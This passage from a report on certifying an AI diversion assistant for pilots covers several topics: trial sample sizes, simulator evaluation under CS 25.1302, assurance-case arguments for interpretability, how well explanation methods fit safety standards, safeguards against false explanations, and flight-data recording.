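| Failures allowed | Trials to support 95% success | Trials to support 99.9% success | Chance that a page 99% of pilots can read passes the 95% test |
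|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | about 4,740 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | about 6,300 | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | about 10,500 | 98% |

The company has to choose a row before the trial. If it tests 59 pilots, sees one failure and then adds 34 more pilots to reach the next row, it gives the display two chances to pass. A page that only 95 per cent of pilots can read would then pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. A redesign also needs new cases, because engineers will have made sure that the new version handles the old ones.

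### Why the same few pilots are not enough

Computers can simulate 2,995 flights overnight, but pilots are scarce and expensive, so a company might be tempted to have six pilots do ten trials each and report 60 successes.

Those trials are not independent, because a pilot who misunderstands "margin" in one trial will probably misunderstand it in the next. In the extreme case, each pilot either always reads the page correctly or never does. The company then has only six independent results, and since 0.607⁶ is about 0.05, they support a success rate of only 61 per cent. Statisticians estimate less extreme cases with

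effective trials = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the number of trials, *m* the number per pilot and *ρ* the correlation between two trials by the same pilot. With *ρ* = 0.3, the 60 trials are worth about 16, which would support a success rate of roughly 83 per cent. The formula comes from the study of averages, so it is only a guide when there are no failures.

Scenarios create the same problem. If 59 pilots all see the same wet runway at A, their success is evidence about that scenario and perhaps similar ones, but not about slush at B.

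Testing whether pilots catch errors is also difficult because a planted error surprises a pilot only once. After that, the pilot looks for the next one. To support the claim with 95 per cent confidence that pilots catch at least nine in ten errors, the company would need 29 pilots who each meet one unannounced error and all catch it, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If one pilot misses the error, the company would need 46 in total. With no misses, it would need 299 pilots to support a claim of 99 per cent and 2,995 to support 99.9 per cent.

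Trials with people can support a claim such as "nine in ten" and reveal misreadings that nobody expected. They can also compare two displays, and using the same pilots for both reduces the effect of differences between pilots. But no affordable trial will show that pilots misread a page less than once in 1,000 times.

### Simulator evaluation under CS 25.1302

Aircraft certification already has a way of assessing displays without such figures. CS 25.1302, part of EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes, covers equipment the crew uses in flight. EASA explains in Issue 02 that the rule's first three paragraphs are meant to stop the design from contributing to crew errors. The fourth requires that when errors still occur, the crew can manage them before they endanger the flight. EASA regards the rule and its guidance, AMC 25.1302, as a valid starting point for Level 1 systems such as the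 diversion assistant.

The guidance lets an applicant combine several kinds of evidence, including design descriptions and analyses, evaluations in a mock-up or simulator, and tests of the finished equipment. In a simulator evaluation of the assistant, a crew might fly towards a closed destination with a sick passenger on board and normal radio traffic. The assistant recommends B on the basis of a three-hour-old report of a dry runway. Another pilot mentions over the radio that it is raining heavily at B. Observers note whether the crew checks the time of the runway report, asks for a new one and reconsiders A. Afterwards, they ask the crew what each figure on the page meant.

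If two of 12 crews overlook the time because it is in small grey type, the evaluation has found a design fault, although 12 crews are far too few to estimate how often pilots would miss the time in service. The company can enlarge the type and repeat the scenario with new crews.

EASA states in its summary of the guidance on managing crew errors that the probabilities of error cannot be predicted. This is a problem for a company whose safety assessment relies on such a probability by assuming that pilots will catch nine in ten wrong recommendations. A successful evaluation under CS 25.1302 would show that the design is sound but would not justify the figure. The company would need either the separate trial with 29 or more pilots or a safety assessment that relies less on the pilots.

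Air traffic control has no equivalent rule. EASA notes that the European regulation for air traffic services contains no human-factors requirements for the design of equipment. When a provider changes its system, the safety assessment has to cover the people involved, but only as far as safety is concerned. For anything more, EASA refers applicants to existing guidance such as the Human Performance Assessment Process from SESAR, Europe's air traffic modernisation programme.

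### Turning the evidence into an argument

An assessor who receives test results, simulator reports and proofs still needs to know why they are sufficient together. An assurance case explains this through a structured argument that the system has a required property in a stated context. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes how engineers build one. They state a claim, define its terms, choose and justify a way of arguing for it, and break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

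Goal structuring notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the 1990s, draws the argument as a diagram. For the requirement on stated reasons, part of the diagram might contain these elements:

- Goal (the claim): In at least 99.9 per cent of cases, the stated reason decided the recommendation.
- Context: This software version, within the ODD in the manual.
- Strategy (the way of arguing): Treat right and wrong recommendations separately.
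- Solution (the evidence): 2,995 reruns in each group without a mismatch.
- Assumption: The planted faults resemble those that will occur in service.

Solid arrows connect a claim to what supports it, and hollow arrows connect it to its context. A reviewer would probably challenge the assumption, which could easily be missing from a test report.

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument of this kind. Its top claim is that a machine-learning model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The company must specify what it is explaining, what "interpretable" means here, and the context. These answers depend on why it needs explanations. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* contrasts a project that has to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one where no accident is permissible, so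 engineers must be able to predict the model's behaviour. For the diversion assistant, the purpose is to let pilots catch a wrong recommendation before they follow it.

Under the top claim, the company argues that it has the right method, the right context and the right format.

The claim about the method has two parts. The method must explain the right thing, which for the pilot means this recommendation and not the model in general. It must also be faithful enough to the model, and the company would cite its reruns as evidence of this. Ward and Habli warn that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead, for instance because they may not capture causes.

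The claim about context covers time, setting and audience. In Ward and Habli's examples, a diagnostic tool may have to explain every prediction, while a self-driving car may need to provide an explanation only after an incident. An explanation available only to engineers in an office is useless to a doctor in the clinic. For the assistant, the company would argue that the page appears on the cockpit display within two seconds and contains the information pilots need rather than what would interest engineers.

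The claim about format is that the audience can understand the explanation and finds it relevant. The trial with 59 pilots would support the part about understanding.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that detects eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently the patient needs a specialist. Clinicians also identify the tissues before they reach a diagnosis, so they can follow the system's logic and inspect the map. Ward and Habli consider the explanation of the system's structure faithful by definition, because the explanation is the structure itself.

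That is true of the two steps but not of what happens inside them. The second network could base its diagnosis on an accidental feature of the map, and a clinician would not learn this by looking at the map. The evidence in the example is the map and the system's structure, and it includes no measurement of whether clinicians spot more errors with the map. The pattern also sets no figure for "sufficiently" interpretable or "suitably" faithful, so a company has to set its own thresholds. For the diversion assistant, the company would also need to add claims about the model's limits and uncertainty, and a claim that pilots judge recommendations better with the explanation than without it.

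A safety argument can be complete on paper and still be unsound. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence that could have gone against the company, such as results from tests with planted faults, rather than a survey of how much pilots like the display.

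### Fitting explanations into the wider safety case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, covers the whole machine-learning component. It combines argument patterns with a six-stage process for producing the evidence, from defining the component's role to its use in service. Ward and Habli's pattern, which covers only interpretability, would be one branch of the resulting safety case.

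Ward and Habli likewise want the argument to develop along with the model. An early version might use explanations to find gaps in the data, and later versions might use them to help choose a model and find its weaknesses. Only the version for a system in service covers explaining individual decisions to operators. This fits EASA's division between development and operational explainability. An explanation can therefore support the safety case even if pilots never see it.

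*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) places explanation methods in a safety argument and concludes that they are valuable but not sufficient on their own.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question whether traditional safety cases suit modern AI. Those cases assume a fixed design, known failure modes and a specification to test against. But developers of large generative models often discover what a model can do only after training it. They may have no correct answers to compare its output with, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore propose templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and want companies to update the case as new test results and operating data come in.

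Most of these difficulties do not affect the landing-distance model, because its developers can freeze it and every landing eventually provides a correct answer to check it against. The difficulties would affect a language model that rephrases the assistant's reasons. If the supplier updated that model, the company's tests of the wording would no longer apply to the software in the aircraft. The company would have to insist on a fixed version of the model or use fixed sentences instead.

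### What kind of explanation a standard calls for

Ward and Habli let the company choose the "right method", so it could enter "SHAP" without asking whether a list of scores can support the claim. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) try to settle this in *Output Type Before Quality* by comparing what road-vehicle safety standards require with what each kind of explanation contains.

Priyadershi and colleagues drew their criteria from AMLAS and three ISO documents. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics, ISO 21448 with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 with AI in vehicles. The researchers picked out the clauses that explicitly or implicitly require explanatory evidence, assigned each to a stage in the system's life, and turned them into 19 criteria across seven stages. They then assessed whether each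 of six kinds of explanation could in principle satisfy each criterion, scoring it 2 if it could, 1 if it partly could, and 0 if it could not.

One criterion for hazard identification requires a chain from a condition, such as glare, through an error in the AI to dangerous behaviour. SHAP cannot supply this chain, even with better software, because it produces only a ranked list of inputs. A structural causal model can, because it consists of arrows from causes to effects, with rules for what happens when somebody changes a cause. On the four criteria for this stage, the causal model scored 8 out of 8, and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scored 3. The lead is therefore (8 − 3) / 8, or 62.5 per cent. Priyadershi and colleagues treat a causal method as necessary when the lead is at least 30 per cent.

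| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Causal method necessary (lead of 62.5%) |
| Safety requirements | Tie; SHAP also admissible |
| Data management | Causal method necessary (lead of 50%) |
| Model development | Written reasoning scores highest |
| Verification | Tie; SHAP and Grad-CAM also admissible |
| Monitoring in service | Tie between causal models and written reasoning |
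| Incident investigation | Causal method necessary (lead of 50%) |

"Written reasoning" here means short statements that a driving model produces with each decision, naming an action, its target and a reason.

Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how one reads the standards. Where a standard requires causes, they take it to mean showing what would happen if somebody intervened, rather than giving a well-reasoned account. Where it requires a company to identify insufficiencies in its data, they include under-represented triggering conditions. They concede that other readings would favour causal methods less. Five of the 19 criteria formalise what a clause implies instead of following its wording. The researchers, who all work for NVIDIA, also scored the methods themselves, and NVIDIA supplied the driving model and data for their trial. They plan to have outside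 raters repeat the scoring and promise to downgrade any verdict that the raters dispute.

A high score means only that a method produces the right kind of statement, so a causal model with its arrows in the wrong places would score just as well. In the trial, on 1,996 driving clips, Priyadershi and colleagues disturbed the camera images in seven ways, including fog and changes in brightness. Under their main setting, the fitted causal model detected an effect on the planned path for only three of these, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips detected an effect for all seven. When they tried to infer the cause from the system's behaviour, they were right 30.4 per cent of the time, no better than always guessing the most common cause.

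For the diversion assistant, the gap between methods may be smaller than it appears in the table. Rerunning the software with "dry" in place of "wet" is an intervention on the model, even if the display presents the result as a simple counterfactual.

### When the explanation software fails

The explanation program can fail even when the model works perfectly. Leue and colleagues make such failures easier to see by treating the explaining system and the system it explains as potentially separate, each with its own context. The assistant's explanation program might run on another computer a few seconds after the prediction and read a runway report that has changed in the meantime. It could also attach the reason for the previous recommendation to the new one, or be an older version that does not support an input the model now uses.

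The safety assessment should distinguish a missing explanation from a false one. Pilots can see that a page is blank, but "dry runway" looks the same whether or not the model assumed a dry runway. A company can reduce the risk of showing a false explanation by giving every prediction an identification number that covers its inputs and software version. The display shows an explanation only if its number matches the prediction's, and otherwise shows "Reasons unavailable". To test the safeguard, engineers can delay explanations, mix versions and cut messages short.

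If the safety assessment depends on the explanation to help pilots catch errors, the assistant should withdraw its recommendation when the explanation is missing. Otherwise pilots would receive the recommendation without the safeguard that made it acceptable. The effort put into developing the explanation program should reflect the harm a false explanation could do, even if the company regards the explanation page as "only information".

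Checks also have to continue after the first approval. EASA expects a company that reuses a model to satisfy EXP-04 to EXP-09 again, even if only the platform running the trained model changes. These objectives cover confidence, monitoring and recording. A sensible company would also repeat its fidelity tests, because different rounding on a new processor could change a close decision between two airports.

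### Recording what happened

Operational records can reveal problems that did not appear in trials. Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and interacted with its operator. EXP-08 adds the results of monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence to this data.

EASA describes three uses for the data. An airline monitors how its crews use the system, as part of its safety management. The manufacturer looks for unexpected behaviour across the fleet, including drift. Accident investigators reconstruct the sequence of events to prevent another accident, not to establish responsibility. One recording system may serve several of these uses, but only the investigators need a recorder that can survive a crash.

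Recording should start automatically, no later than the AI system itself, and continue while the system operates. For routine monitoring, EASA wants enough data to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, and to follow long-term trends. For investigations, the record should also show when communication between the system and its operator broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the operator's workstation. Whoever is entitled to the data also needs the tools to convert it into a readable form.

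For the diversion assistant, the record should include:

- every input, with its source and time;
- the predictions, their upper limits and any warnings;
- the step that decided the recommendation, and any excluded airports;
- the exact page that the pilot saw, and for how long;
- the pilot's requests for more detail, and the airport chosen;
- the versions of the model and the explanation program.

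The record must include both the page the assistant showed the pilot and the calculation behind it. Investigators need the calculation to check whether the page was true, and they need the page because an explanation reconstructed from the calculation might be correct but never have reached the display. They also need an archived copy of the software so that they can rerun the flight with one input changed. Even a complete record will not show whether the pilot read the page.

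The record can also add to the evidence from simulator trials, but slowly. If 300 pilots each receive 20 recommendations a year and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the fleet will receive six wrong ones a year. Collecting 29 of them would take about five years, and somebody would have to establish afterwards that each one was wrong. Meanwhile, the airline can watch for signs of trouble, such as crews who accept every recommendation within two seconds.

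Other industries may soon have a common format for such records. A draft standard on AI system logging from ISO/IEC (2025) covers what to log, how to structure the entries, and the trade-offs with privacy, security and performance. Pilots will care particularly about privacy if the recorder films their workstation.

### Published applications

In Issue 02, EASA tried out its objectives on examples including a camera-based landing aid from Daedalean, an automatic taxiing system with Boeing, and software that looks for damage in X-ray images. EASA describes these as demonstrators and says it applied the guidelines to them only partially.

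In Britain, the air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter run Project Bluebird, a research programme. Its researchers built a computer replica of the London Area Control Centre from data on more than 20 million flights, and used it to train a reinforcement-learning agent that manages aircraft. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is an assurance case study of the agent, with explainability as its goal. The European project SafeTeam investigates approval and certification issues, including explainability, for digital assistants in air traffic operations.

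None of these examples is a certificate or an operational approval, so they do not show how much evidence an authority would accept for EXP-17 or how many pilots it would want in a trial. EASA's 2026 conference paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants early on, including whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, what the authority can review directly, and what may need independent assessment. The company behind the diversion assistant would benefit from agreeing on the thresholds and sample sizes at that stage, before it has seen any results.
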